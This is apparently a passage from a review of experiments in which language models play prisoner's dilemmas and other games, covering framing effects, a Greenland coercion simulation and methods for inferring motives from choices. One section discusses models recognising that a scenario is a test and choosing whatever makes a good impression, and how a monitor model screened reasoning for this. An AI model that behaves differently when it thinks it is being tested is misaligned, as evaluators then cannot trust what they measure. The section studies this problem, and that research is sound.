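| The persona | A selfless philanthropist, or a ruthless trader |
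| Preceding text or images | A picture of a kind or a selfish person |

An instructed goal goes further than the others, because it tells the model what to pursue as well as how to see the game.

Any of these changes may alter what a player believes about its partner. For instance, an inequality-averse player may cooperate only if it thinks its partner is at least 78% likely to cooperate. If a friendly name raises that estimate from 70% to 80%, the player switches from defecting to cooperating, even though its preferences haven't changed.

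A frame may also change how much weight a player gives the other player's payoff, since a player may value a friend's points more than a rival's. It may change which norm seems to apply, because people expect sharing in a community and hard bargaining in a market. Finally, it may change how the model interprets the task. The same payoff table could be an exercise in game theory, a role to play or a test of good conduct, and each calls for a different answer.

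One rewording can do several of these things at once. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) contains two prompts for the same ten-round game, both with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and the goal of maximising total points. The first names the prisoner's dilemma and offers the actions "Cooperate" and "Defect". The second leaves out the name, mentions "another participant" and offers a choice between cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person for personal gain. A model that cooperated more under the second prompt might be avoiding exploitation, expecting a nicer partner or failing to recognise a famous game.

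### The Community Game and the Wall Street Game

In the best-known framing experiment on people, Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross (2004) had participants play seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and varied only its name, calling it either the Community Game or the Wall Street Game. Cooperation was about 35 percentage points higher when it was called the Community Game. The players' reputations did not predict who would cooperate.

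*Social framing effects* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2012) concludes that the name of a game changes people's beliefs about what others will do, not their preferences. When both players chose at the same time, people cooperated more in a "Community Game" than in a "Stock Market Game". The difference vanished when uncertainty about the partner was removed, either by giving only one player a choice or by having the players move one after the other. If the name had created a desire to cooperate, that desire should have survived in both versions.

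This explanation still requires a motive other than self-interest, because in a one-shot game, expecting more cooperation from others only changes the behaviour of people who are willing to cooperate if others do.

Later experiments make the effect look less dependable. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) lists eleven experiments with labels of this kind. The differences range from Liberman's 35 points to 9 points in the opposite direction. No experiment that compared a label with a neutral description found a statistically significant effect. Liberman's experiment had only 48 participants, while the one by Ellingsen and colleagues had 448 and found a difference of 18.5 points.

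The same paper reports a new experiment with 188 people in public goods games. Over ten rounds with changing partners, participants contributed more when the game was called the "Community Game" than when it was called the "Wall Street Game", but the name had no clear effect in a single round. The researchers had also measured how much each person cared about others' payoffs. This measure predicted contributions best in the Community Game, whereas people in the Wall Street Game seemed to disregard their own social preferences. A name may therefore change how far people act on their preferences without changing the preferences themselves.

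The effect can reverse. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) found higher contributions in the "Wall Street" version of a game where players moved in sequence. The difference disappeared after controlling for players' beliefs about others, including what they thought others expected of them. This fits better with framing that works through beliefs than with a fixed association between "community" and kindness.

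Dictator games provide a further check because the dictator doesn't have to predict what the recipient will do. In *Do People Care about Social Context?*, Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues (2011) tested social labels in these games and found that preferences were robust to them. Krupka and Weber's dictators did respond to a change from giving to taking, but that changed what they had to do, not just what the game was called.

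*Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* finds that the associations people bring to a public goods game influence them much as labels do, so leaving out the game's name does not remove this kind of influence. A language model is trained on far more text about games than any participant in these experiments has read, so even a "neutral" prompt probably evokes many associations.

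### Stories and personas in early models

Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, varied the story independently of the payoffs. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 play four games, and combined each game with several background stories. The stories were about two chief executives from different firms, two industry leaders making a commitment on environmental rules, two colleagues competing for a promotion, and two friends trying to reach a compromise.

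GPT-3.5 responded strongly to the story and showed little grasp of how the games differed. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) ranks Llama 2 first of the three for abstract strategic reasoning and GPT-4 second. GPT-4 mostly followed the structure of the game, but Phelps and Russell report that in the prisoner's dilemma it cooperated at the maximum rate when the players were friends and at the minimum rate in the other stories.

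A model that compared only its own points would treat friends and executives the same. GPT-4 may have expected a friend to cooperate, valued a friend's points more or applied a norm of loyalty, and the story about friends is consistent with all three explanations. Lorè and Heydari regard any influence of context as a lapse in rationality that also leaves models open to manipulation through framing. That judgement is too harsh if the story contains real information about the partner, because it is reasonable to expect more cooperation from a friend than from a competitor.

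Phelps and Russell varied the player instead of the partner by giving GPT-3.5 cooperative, competitive, altruistic or selfish personas, each in three wordings. One selfish persona was a "cunning strategist", and one altruistic persona was a social worker. A control group received a blank persona, "You are a helpful assistant" or "You are a participant in a psychology experiment". To keep incidental wording from driving the results, they randomly varied details such as the labels, the order of the options, the partner's pronoun and whether the prompt was in capital letters. This gave them 450 simulated participants.

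The personas worked to some extent, more clearly in the one-shot dictator game than in the six-round prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperative personas showed some signs of reciprocating.

The prompt also told every player, whatever its persona, that "the object is to earn as much money as possible", then asked for decisions consistent with the assigned role. These instructions conflicted for an altruistic character, so a generous choice may only mean that the model gave priority to the role. The experiment is good evidence that GPT-3.5 could turn a description of a character into suitable behaviour, but much weaker evidence of what the model would do without a character to play. The ability to play a character also has limits in newer models, since the five models that Han and colleagues tested cooperated more as "selfish" players when the penalties were small.

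### One word can be enough

For some models, cooperation depends heavily on the names of the actions. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had copies of four open models play 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. When the models had to answer immediately with "Cooperate" or "Defect", Llama 3 70B and the 32B and 72B versions of Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round of every run, even though the prompt identified mutual defection as the equilibrium. Llama 3 8B almost always defected.

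The researchers then changed the prompt one feature at a time. Full cooperation continued when they removed the game's name, rescaled the payoffs or deleted the statement about the equilibrium, but stopped when they replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" with neutral labels. They also tried 48 games with random payoffs and neutral labels. Some of these games were dilemmas, and no model always cooperated in any of them.

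No utility function based only on payoffs can explain this, because the payoffs were the same under both sets of labels. The word "cooperate" may invoke a norm, since people generally use it with approval. It may also just be a word that a helpful assistant is likely to produce. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, Llama 3 70B defected almost every time and the two Qwen models mostly defected, even though the option was still labelled "cooperate". If the label had invoked a firmly held norm, the models should have cooperated more often than this after reasoning.

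The neutral labels did not make the models good strategists either. Over the 48 random games, Qwen 2.5 72B played close to an equilibrium in 42% of cases and Llama 3 70B in none, so removing the word did not reveal a careful calculation of payoffs.

This result cannot explain cooperation in general, because when Pal and colleagues labelled the actions L and R, most of the models they tested still opened with cooperation. Labels strongly affect some models, but others cooperate even when the labels are neutral.

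### Stories in newer models

A friendly story does not always change how models behave. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reworded their public goods game as a community project in which "community members" make "investments", without changing the mechanics. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.8 of its 20 tokens, compared with 18.7 in the original version. The researchers conclude that strategy matters more than phrasing, but Llama was already so close to the maximum that a friendlier story could hardly raise its contributions. With the new wording, o1-mini's share of free-riding fell substantially, from 69.3% to 45.7%.

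*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used much more detailed stories. Its 1,535 scenarios include 490 prisoner's dilemmas built from published lists of AI risks. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state faces the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated in 98% of the prisoner's dilemmas, GPT-5.2 in 59% and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%. Models defected more often when they were shown the payoffs explicitly or when the story was removed.

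Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in 75% of these stories. The same model consistently defected in the one-shot games of Tewolde and colleagues, where its instructions were to maximise its points. The goal and the content of the stories each explain part of this gap. An arms race endangers people who aren't players, so a model may choose restraint to protect them even if it gives no weight to the rival state's interests. Detailed stories like this often add consequences that the payoff table leaves out, in which case they change more than the framing.

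### Pictures and colours

In *The Effects of Visual Priming on Cooperative Behavior in Vision-Language Models*, Ong (2026) tested primes with no such consequences. Ong showed six older vision-language models a picture of either a kind, helpful person or a selfish, aggressive one before they chose between C and D. There were 30 pictures of each type, and each model answered 200 times per picture. The prompt described a repeated game but stated that there had been no earlier rounds, so every answer was an opening move.

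A second experiment presented the payoff table as an image. One version shaded mutual cooperation green and mutual defection red, and the other swapped the colours. The table below shows how often each model cooperated.

| Model | Kind picture | Selfish picture | Cooperation in green | Cooperation in red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 98.4% | 98.7% | 91.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 98.4% | 93.0% | 98.3% | 97.9% |
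| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 3.3% | 62.0% | 3.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL | 70.2% | 61.6% | 59.2% | 53.7% |
| Pixtral 12B | 36.8% | 26.7% | 97.0% | 87.7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 20.6% | 20.6% | 41.8% | 40.0% |

Selfish pictures lowered cooperation in every model except Llama 3.2, but only by 1 to 10 percentage points. Seeing any picture had a larger effect on Pixtral, which cooperated 63% of the time without a picture and 37% after a kind one. A drop that large after a kind picture suggests that the picture more likely distracted the model than made it less generous.

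Gemini's response to colour is the most extreme result. Its cooperation fell from 62% to under 4%, although the shading changed neither the payoffs nor anything about the partner. Green often marks correct answers and red wrong ones, so Gemini may have treated the colours as a hint about the task.

Asking the models to reason step by step nearly removed the difference in cooperation between kind and selfish pictures in Qwen and Pixtral. It also lowered both models' cooperation rates, to just over 40% for Qwen and about 19% for Pixtral, whichever type of picture they saw. Telling the models to ignore the image clearly reduced its effect only in GPT-4o.

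### Eight models in a dispute over Greenland

In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) studied priming in a much more complex setting. Eight models took the roles of the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in a dispute over whether the United States should acquire Greenland. In each of five rounds, all six players chose at the same time from eight actions, such as making an offer, appealing to an international institution, applying economic pressure or conceding.

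The researchers counted four of the eight actions as escalation: military posturing, economic pressure, aggressive public statements and withdrawal from an alliance. They compared a baseline with two primes. One presented American acquisition of Greenland as a real possibility, and the other stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination.

| Condition | Share of actions that escalate |
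|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.7% |
| Coercion prime | 28.6% |
| International-law prime | 10.9% |

All eight models moved in the same direction under the coercion prime, but by very different amounts:

| Model | Baseline | Coercion prime | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.065 | 0.248 | +0.183 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.073 | 0.233 | +0.160 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.053 | 0.206 | +0.153 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.073 | 0.207 | +0.134 |
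| Grok 4.2 | 0.089 | 0.213 | +0.124 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.082 | 0.162 | +0.080 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.066 | 0.135 | +0.070 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.061 | 0.077 | +0.015 |

Adl and Williams describe these figures as escalation rates, but an overall baseline of 10.7% can't be the average of eight rates all below 9%. The figures probably come from the researchers' composite index, which combines escalation with broken commitments and norm violations.

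The 10.9% result for international law comes from games without the coercion prime, so it shows only that stressing the law left escalation unchanged. Adl and Williams write that legal framing can offset the effect of coercion, but testing this would require comparing the coercion prime alone with both primes together. Their design includes a "mixed" condition, but their test of the law prime does not use it.

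The data have serious defects. The archive of 3,615 games mixes real calls to the models with output from a mock program that stood in for them. The researchers classify 2,185 games as real, 1,160 as mock and 270 as uncertain. They classify no Danish or Chinese games as real, so they base their main conclusions on the English games, which they call the confirmatory sample.

That sample apparently still contains mock games. The archive holds 2,572 English games, of which 317 are mock and 70 uncertain. Each game produces 30 actions, so together they produce 77,160. The researchers excluded 23 actions for technical reasons, which leaves 77,137, exactly the size of the confirmatory sample. They therefore seem to have removed the games in other languages but kept all 387 mock or uncertain games, about 15% of the English games.

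If those games make up the same share of each condition, they can account for at most 15 of the 17.9 percentage points between the baseline and the coercion prime, and only if every doubtful action was an escalation under the prime and none was an escalation at baseline. The program also recorded each failed call as a cooperative offer, which lowered the measured escalation. Failed calls affected between 9% and 14% of each model's rounds. Both kinds of error would have to be spread very unevenly across the two conditions to remove the whole difference, so the coercion prime probably did increase escalation. The size of the increase is uncertain, and Claude's small change could easily be an artefact.

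Escalation here also differs from defection in a social dilemma, because economic pressure counts as escalation whether the United States uses it to acquire territory or Denmark uses it to resist. The prime included information about the danger the players faced, so a model that became more hostile may have been responding to a new belief about the others. However, expectations about hostile players did not always increase escalation. The researchers predicted that prompting Russia to act as a spoiler would raise overall escalation, but it was 16.1% with the prompt and 22.2% without it.

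### Recognising the game, or the test

A model may also recognise the experiment. If it identifies a prisoner's dilemma, it can repeat the textbook argument for defection or the equally familiar lesson that people do better by cooperating. If it identifies a test of its conduct, it may choose whatever makes a good impression. In both cases, its choice reflects what it has learned about such situations and may tell researchers little about how it would behave in an unfamiliar one.

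Researchers usually avoid the words "cooperate" and "defect" by giving the options neutral labels, such as the colours Gao and Raffo used. Three of the five small models they tested still cooperated at least 87% of the time, whether their partner stayed the same or changed. Those two words can't explain the result, but a preference for blue or for the first option could, because blue always stands for cooperation and comes first in the published prompt. The study also had no version with the undisguised labels for comparison.

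Ong's prompt only partly disguises the game. It describes a competition and counts dollars lost instead of points won, but it calls the two actions C and D, the standard abbreviations for cooperate and defect. Cook and colleagues disguised the dictator game much more thoroughly, as a currency trade, and offers generally fell towards zero, perhaps partly because the models no longer recognised the game.

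Cobben and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read the written reasoning of ten models for signs that a model had identified the situation as a test and changed its behaviour to pass. Claude Sonnet 5 found such signs in 0.34% of the samples overall, and in no more than 2% of any single model's samples.

This is reassuring about explicit attempts to pass the test, but a model can recognise a test without saying so in writing, and the judge looked for recognition that also changed the behaviour. The scenarios were also realistic stories, which are harder to recognise as tests than a bare table of payoffs. Many of the game experiments ask for a single letter and leave no reasoning to inspect. Researchers could at least ask each model afterwards which game it had played and compare the answers across disguises, although a model may name a game that didn't influence its choice.

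### Does a stable motive survive?

A critic can use these results to argue against searching for motives at all. On this view, a model with a stable motive should make the same choice whenever the payoffs are the same. But models change their choices with names, stories, personas and even colours, so the critic concludes that they have no stable motive and that any motive researchers report comes from the prompt.

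The problem is the first premise, which holds only for a player who cares about nothing but payoffs and whose beliefs and understanding of the task stay fixed. A norm is meant to depend on context, so people can haggle at a market and split the bill evenly with friends without changing their values.

Krupka and Weber's utility function, which gives the appropriateness of an action a weight γ, makes this precise. Suppose a player cares equally about norms in two games with the usual payoffs, so γ is 1.5 in both. In a community project, cooperating has an appropriateness of +1 and defecting −1, so the norm term lowers the utility of defecting by 3 compared with cooperating. That exceeds the 2 points the player could gain by exploiting a cooperator, so it cooperates. In a trading contest, the ratings are +0.2 and −0.2, so the difference is only 0.6. That is less than the 1 point the player gains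 by defecting even against a defector, so it defects.

This reply is convincing only if researchers measure appropriateness first, as Krupka and Weber did, and then use it to predict how choices will change. None of the framing experiments on models described here did this. Researchers could also let the partner move first, as Ellingsen and colleagues did. If a friendly name then no longer affected choices, its earlier effect probably came from beliefs about the partner.

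The reply also fits some frames much better than others, because a signed contract or a friendship gives a reason to act differently, while a green table cell or the size of the units does not. When Han and colleagues multiplied the penalties, Grok 4.20's cooperation rose and fell irregularly, a pattern that doesn't match any familiar norm.

A large framing effect is still compatible with a stable motive, though not necessarily concern for the partner. If Gemini 2.0 Flash reliably chooses whatever the prompt seems to mark as correct, it would look cooperative when given one table and selfish when given the other, without any regard for the partner.

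## Fitting a utility function to choices

If a model has a stable motive, researchers can try to measure it. They assume that a utility function produces the model's choices and estimate the function's weights from those choices. Cook and colleagues estimated weights for guilt and envy this way, and Adl and Williams estimated weights for five motives in the Greenland game. Two fields developed the method independently, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Economists call it structural estimation, and computer scientists call it inverse reinforcement learning.

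### From choices to weights

Researchers start by listing the features of each action that might matter to the player. In the usual prisoner's dilemma, three features are enough to compare an altruist with a player who follows the rule "don't defect":

| Player's action | Partner's action | Own payoff | Partner's payoff | Breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 | 0 |
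| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

They then assume that utility is a weighted sum of these features:

utility = own payoff + *w* × partner's payoff − *c* × (1 if the player defects, otherwise 0)

Here *w* is the weight on the partner's points, as before, and *c* is how many points breaking the rule is worth to the player.

A player who always picked the option with the higher utility would never vary its choice in the same situation. Models often do, so the next step turns utilities into probabilities. The usual formula is the logit rule, which computer scientists call softmax:

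chance of cooperating = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ*D*))

*D* is the utility of cooperating minus the utility of defecting, and exp(*x*) is *e* raised to the power *x*. The choice precision, λ (lambda), is how reliably the player picks the option with the higher utility. If λ is 1, the chance of cooperating is 50% when *D* is 0, 73% when *D* is 1 and 95% when *D* is 3. If λ is 0, the player chooses at random. With more than two actions, the chance of choosing each one is proportional to exp(λ × its utility).

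The economist Daniel McFadden derived this rule in the early 1970s by assuming that a random disturbance is added to the utility of each option and that the player picks the highest total. The rule is only a convenient approximation for people, but *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that it is exact for a language model that answers with a single token, because the model uses the same formula to turn its scores for the possible tokens into probabilities. A higher temperature means a lower precision.

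In the last step, researchers look for the weights that make the observed choices most probable. For example, a model that knows its partner will cooperate might itself cooperate in 60 of 100 runs. If λ is fixed at 1 and *c* at 0, a *w* of 0.5 makes cooperating worth 4.5 and defecting 5, so the predicted cooperation rate is 38%. The likelihood of the data is the product of the probabilities of all 100 choices, here 0.38⁶⁰ × 0.62⁴⁰. Raising *w* to 0.8 brings the predicted rate to 60% and makes the observed choices about 25,000 times more probable. No other value of *w* does noticeably better, so 0.8 is the estimate.

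This procedure works only if the model's choices vary. If the model cooperates in all 100 runs, as many models do, a larger *w* always makes the data slightly more probable, so no value is best and the search stops at whatever limit the researchers set.

### An altruist and a norm-follower

The estimate of 0.8 is based on the assumption that the model is an altruist. Suppose instead that *w* is 0 and the model follows the rule against defecting, with a *c* of 2.4. Against a cooperator, the altruist gets a utility of 3 + 0.8 × 3 = 5.4 from cooperating and 5 from defecting. The norm-follower gets 3 from cooperating and 5 − 2.4 = 2.6 from defecting. The difference is 0.4 in both cases, so with a precision of 1, both cooperate 60% of the time.

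More runs of the same game would measure the 60% more accurately, but they would never reveal which player was making the choices. The two motives lead to different behaviour only when the situation changes:

| Situation | Altruist (*w* = 0.8) | Norm-follower (*c* = 2.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Partner known to cooperate | 60% | 60% |
| Partner known to defect | 90% | 80% |
| Partner known to cooperate, payoffs ten times larger | 98% | about 0% |

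When the partner defects, cooperating lowers the player's payoff by only 1 point and raises the partner's by 4. This raises the altruist's utility difference to 2.2. The norm-follower ignores the partner's gain, so its difference rises only to 1.4.

Multiplying the payoffs by ten has a much larger effect. The altruist now gives up 20 points to give its partner 30, which it values at 24, so cooperating gives it a net utility gain of 4. The norm-follower would also give up 20 points by cooperating, but would avoid a penalty still worth only 2.4.

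### Weights and precision trade off

The gap between 90% and 80% can distinguish an altruist from a norm-follower only if researchers know the player's precision. A norm-follower with a higher precision of 1.8 and a *c* of about 2.2 cooperates with cooperators 60% of the time and with defectors 90% of the time, exactly like the altruist.

Playing against a known cooperator and a known defector yields only two cooperation rates, which are too few to determine the three unknowns *w*, *c* and λ. The game with larger payoffs adds a third rate, which is enough here. The norm-follower with a precision of 1.8 would almost never cooperate in that game, while the altruist nearly always would.

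Precision might also change with the stakes. If noise grew in proportion to the payoffs, λ would fall to 0.1 in the larger game. The altruist would then cooperate 60% of the time and the original norm-follower 15%, so the two would still differ. Another risk is that some language models respond erratically to changes in the size of the numbers, as Han and colleagues found.

A cleaner experiment would change only what the partner gains. If cooperating with a cooperator gave the partner 6 points instead of 3 and the player still gave up 2, the altruist's cooperation rate would rise to 94%, while the norm-follower's would stay at 60% whatever its precision. When Liu and colleagues varied the benefit to others in a similar way in their donation game, the post-trained models' giving hardly changed.

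An experiment can generally separate two motives if it varies a feature that matters to only one of them. It should also leave the player with a real choice, because a weight is hard to estimate from a cooperation rate close to 0% or 100%.

Even if researchers know the temperature setting, they cannot read the weights in a model's utility function directly. Buchanan and Foster point out that another unknown number, a scale factor, converts utility into the model's internal scores. If one model's scores are twice as far apart as another's, its weights may all be twice as large, or its scale factor may be different. Researchers can still compare the ratios of weights within a model without knowing the scale factor. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) fixes the overall size of the weights for this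 reason.

The strength of a model's preference may not be stable either. Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between investments with different returns and risks. All of them avoided risk to some extent, and their rankings of the investments were largely consistent. But moving an option within the list, or adding a clearly worse third option, could change how strongly a model preferred one investment to another.

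The third option changes the odds between the other two, which conflicts with the logit rule's assumption that those odds do not depend on what else is available. Fitted weights are therefore less reliable when researchers offer many actions and some are close substitutes.

### Beliefs can stand in for preferences

So far, the player has known what its partner will do. Usually it has to guess, and researchers do not observe the guess.

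Suppose a player follows the conditional norm "don't exploit a cooperator", with a penalty of *c* for breaking it, and thinks its partner will cooperate with probability *q*. Its utility from cooperating minus its utility from defecting is (*c* − 1)*q* − 1. This difference is 0.8 for a player with *c* = 3 and *q* = 0.9, and also for one with *c* = 4 and *q* = 0.6. Both players cooperate 69% of the time, the first because it is more confident in its partner and the second because it follows the norm more strongly.

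Rawat and Rust describe two common ways around this problem. Researchers can assume that the player's beliefs are correct, or they can study a case where the goal is obvious and infer the beliefs. One study they cite infers the beliefs of professional tennis players, who can safely be assumed to want to win. Neither approach is easy to justify for a chat model in a social dilemma, since the model may have a poor idea of how its partner will play, and its goal is what researchers are trying to infer. Researchers can tell the model what its partner will do, as Abels and colleagues did, but they still have to check that it uses this information.

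### Omitted motives and short-sighted planning

Researchers also choose which features to include. If they leave out the real motive, its effects appear in the weights of the others.

Suppose the norm-follower with a *c* of 2.4 plays equally often against known cooperators and known defectors, and researchers fit a utility function that includes altruism but no norm. The best-fitting *w* is about 0.7. It predicts cooperation rates of 52% against cooperators and 86% against defectors, close to the true rates of 60% and 80%, so the researchers might well accept it. When payoffs are ten times larger, the same weight predicts that the player will cooperate about 73% of the time, but it will almost never cooperate. An omitted motive can therefore go unnoticed in the original game and make predictions badly wrong in another.

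A good fit alone proves little. Rawat and Rust give an extreme example where researchers set the utility of each action to the logarithm of its observed frequency. For a player who cooperates 60% of the time, the utilities are −0.51 for cooperating and −0.92 for defecting. With a precision of 1, the logit rule then predicts exactly 60% cooperation. But this utility function doesn't contain the payoffs, so it cannot predict what the player will do when the payoffs change.

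Errors in planning can look like values in the same way. In a 30-round game against grim trigger, a purely selfish model that looks only one round ahead, as Qwen3-8B often did in the experiments of Jung and colleagues, would defect from the start. It would get 5 + 29 = 34 points and its partner would get 29. If it had always cooperated, each would have got 90.

If researchers assume that the model planned the whole game, they have to explain why it chose 34 points for itself and 29 for its partner over 90 each. Self-interest can't explain that choice, so they would need a *w* below about −0.92. They would then mistake the model's failure to look ahead for a preference for harming its partner.

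### Goals and irrationality

The short-sighted model illustrates a more general problem. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) analyse this problem for human behaviour. They split an agent into a reward function, which describes what it wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all of the agent's mistakes and biases. They ask whether an observer who knows everything the agent would do can work out both parts.

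An observer can't infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour alone. For any behaviour, there is a planner (a rule for turning a reward function into actions) that produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is. The behaviour is therefore compatible with every possible goal.

Consider a model that cooperates in every round. At least four accounts fit its behaviour perfectly:

- It values its partner's points and chooses well.
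- It values nothing, and its planner always cooperates.
- It values only the act of cooperating, and it picks whatever is most rewarding at the moment.
- It dislikes cooperating, and its planner always picks the worst option.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the fourth account, absurd as it sounds. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. The second and third accounts take little more than a description of the behaviour, so they are among the simplest. The fourth reverses both the planner and the reward of a sensible account. Reversing them adds almost nothing to the program, so researchers cannot use simplicity to distinguish what an agent wants from what it wants to avoid.

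A sensible account is probably longer than the second and third, because it has to specify which actions were mistakes and how large the mistakes were. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this at length but do not prove it. They also assume a reasonable programming language, since any account could be the shortest in a contrived one.

More experiments of the same kind would not solve the problem, because the observer in the proof already knows what the agent would do in every situation, and the four accounts still fit its behavior.

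It matters which of the four accounts is right, because they predict the same behaviour only as long as the planner stays the same, and a model's planning can change with more time to think, a better prompt or further training. When Jung and colleagues reminded Qwen to consider the whole game, it cooperated more steadily with generous partners. That makes sense if its earlier defection was an error, but not if defection was itself a goal. This inference assumes that the reminder improved Qwen's planning without changing its goal.

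### What further assumptions make possible

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that researchers need "normative assumptions" about what counts as a sensible goal or a reasonable choice, and that behaviour alone cannot supply them. People make such assumptions constantly. When a chess player loses a queen, spectators assume it was a blunder because they take for granted that the player wants to win.

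Even under the strong assumption that the agent chooses perfectly, its choices can fit more than one reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons: a reward that is the same for every action makes any behaviour optimal, multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which behaviour is optimal, and the observed situations may be too similar to distinguish between two rewards. According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), researchers who can also design the tasks can identify the reward, and the assumption of perfect rationality can be relaxed to some extent but not dropped.

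Another approach is to compare choices made with the same goal under different conditions. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) studies two agents who share a reward function but discount the future differently or face different consequences for their actions. In suitable cases, comparing their behaviour identifies the reward up to an added constant, which has no effect on choices. Language models seem well suited to such experiments because researchers can put them in as many games as they like, but a model's motive may change with the game, as the framing experiments suggest. If it does, the two sets of choices do not come from the same reward function.

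Researchers sometimes fix the value of one action in advance, for example by assuming that doing nothing is worth 0. Rawat and Rust warn that if this value is wrong, the model can still fit the observed choices perfectly but make false predictions about new conditions.

The logit rule is itself an assumption about planning. It allows for mistakes, but it assumes that mistakes which lose more utility are rarer, and it does not allow for a consistent bias. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out how far real behaviour can depart from several standard rules of this kind before the inferred reward becomes wrong. The short-sighted player departs too far from the logit rule because it makes the same large mistake every time.

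### The weights in the Greenland study

To fit their weights, Adl and Williams gave each of the eight possible actions a score for its effect on the player and on the other party, and they marked the actions that violate a norm. Their utility function is:

utility = α × own gain + β × kindness × other's gain − γ × gap between the gains − δ × norm violation − η × broken commitment

Kindness is +1 if the other party's latest action was cooperative, −1 if it was an escalation and 0 if it was neutral. A positive β therefore means the player reciprocates cooperation and retaliates against escalation. Positive values of γ, δ and η mean the player avoids unequal gains, norm violations and broken commitments, respectively.

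Adl and Williams also used a simplified version of the game to derive when the United States should choose not to use coercion. The condition is 3β + 4γ > α, which means that reciprocity and inequality aversion together must outweigh self-interest. The last column of the table shows by how much each model meets this condition.

| Model | Own payoff (α) | Reciprocity (β) | Inequality (γ) | Norms (δ) | Consistency (η) | 3β + 4γ − α |
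|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 2.19 | 0.19 | 5.00 | −1.17 | 0.30 | 18.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 2.65 | 0.24 | 4.58 | −0.62 | 0.49 | 16.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.50 | 1.12 | 3.25 | 1.06 | 2.00 | 11.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5.00 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 0.56 | 1.48 | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.82 | 1.23 | 2.97 | 1.89 | 1.20 | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.55 | 1.51 | 1.88 | 4.64 | 2.65 | 7.5 |
| Grok 4.2 | 2.81 | 0.22 | 1.19 | 1.82 | 2.77 | 2.6 |
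| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.79 | 0.15 | 1.12 | 1.41 | 2.13 | 2.1 |

All eight models meet the condition, Kimi by the widest margin. But Kimi also escalated the most, with an escalation rate of 31.7% in the English games, compared with 8.4% for Claude, which escalated the least. GLM has the second-widest margin and had the second-highest escalation score under the coercion prime.

Adl and Williams conclude that the condition is necessary for cooperation but not sufficient. Their results support only the claim that it is not sufficient, because testing whether it is necessary would require at least one model that doesn't meet it.

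The condition leaves out norms and consistency, and Kimi's negative weight on norms may explain some of its escalation. But it is still odd that the model with the strongest apparent dislike of inequality was the most hostile. This could result from how the actions were scored. If a generous offer counts as helping one side much more than the other, and a hostile statement counts as changing little for either, a model that often makes hostile statements will appear to dislike inequality.

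Adl and Williams tested some of their scoring choices by raising or lowering each payoff score by 25%. No weight moved by more than 0.25, so the results don't depend on the exact payoff scores. But they kept the same five features, the same list of norm violations, and the same method for detecting broken commitments, which searches the models' written explanations for set patterns of words.

The features leave out at least two plausible motives. A model playing Russia or the United States may do what it thinks that government would do. The utility function also counts only the immediate effects of an action, although each game lasts five rounds. A selfish player that retaliates now to discourage later hostility would therefore appear to care about reciprocity.

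### How accurate are these weights?

Two estimates, Mistral's weight on its own payoff and Kimi's weight on inequality, reached 5, the upper limit of the search for the best weights. For both, the reported 95% confidence interval runs from 5.00 to 5.00 because the search hit the limit nearly every time the researchers resampled the data, so the interval doesn't show that the estimates are precise. The best-fitting values may be much higher, and stopping the search at 5 can distort the same model's other weights.

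The other intervals are probably too narrow as well. Adl and Williams calculated them by resampling individual actions as if they were independent, even though the 30 actions in a game depend on one another.

They also tested whether their method could recover known weights. They made up 100 sets of weights, simulated 40 choices from each and estimated the weights from those choices. The average error was smallest for norms, at 56% of the parameter's range, and largest for consistency, at 106%. Errors that large could make a very high weight appear very low.

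This test is harsher than the real analysis, which used about 9,000 to 10,600 choices per model. If errors shrink with the square root of the number of choices, as they normally do, 9,000 choices would reduce them to about a fifteenth of their size in this test. The five features also vary independently enough for the method to distinguish them in principle. A recovery test with 9,000 simulated choices would have been more informative, although it would still assume that the utility function is correct.

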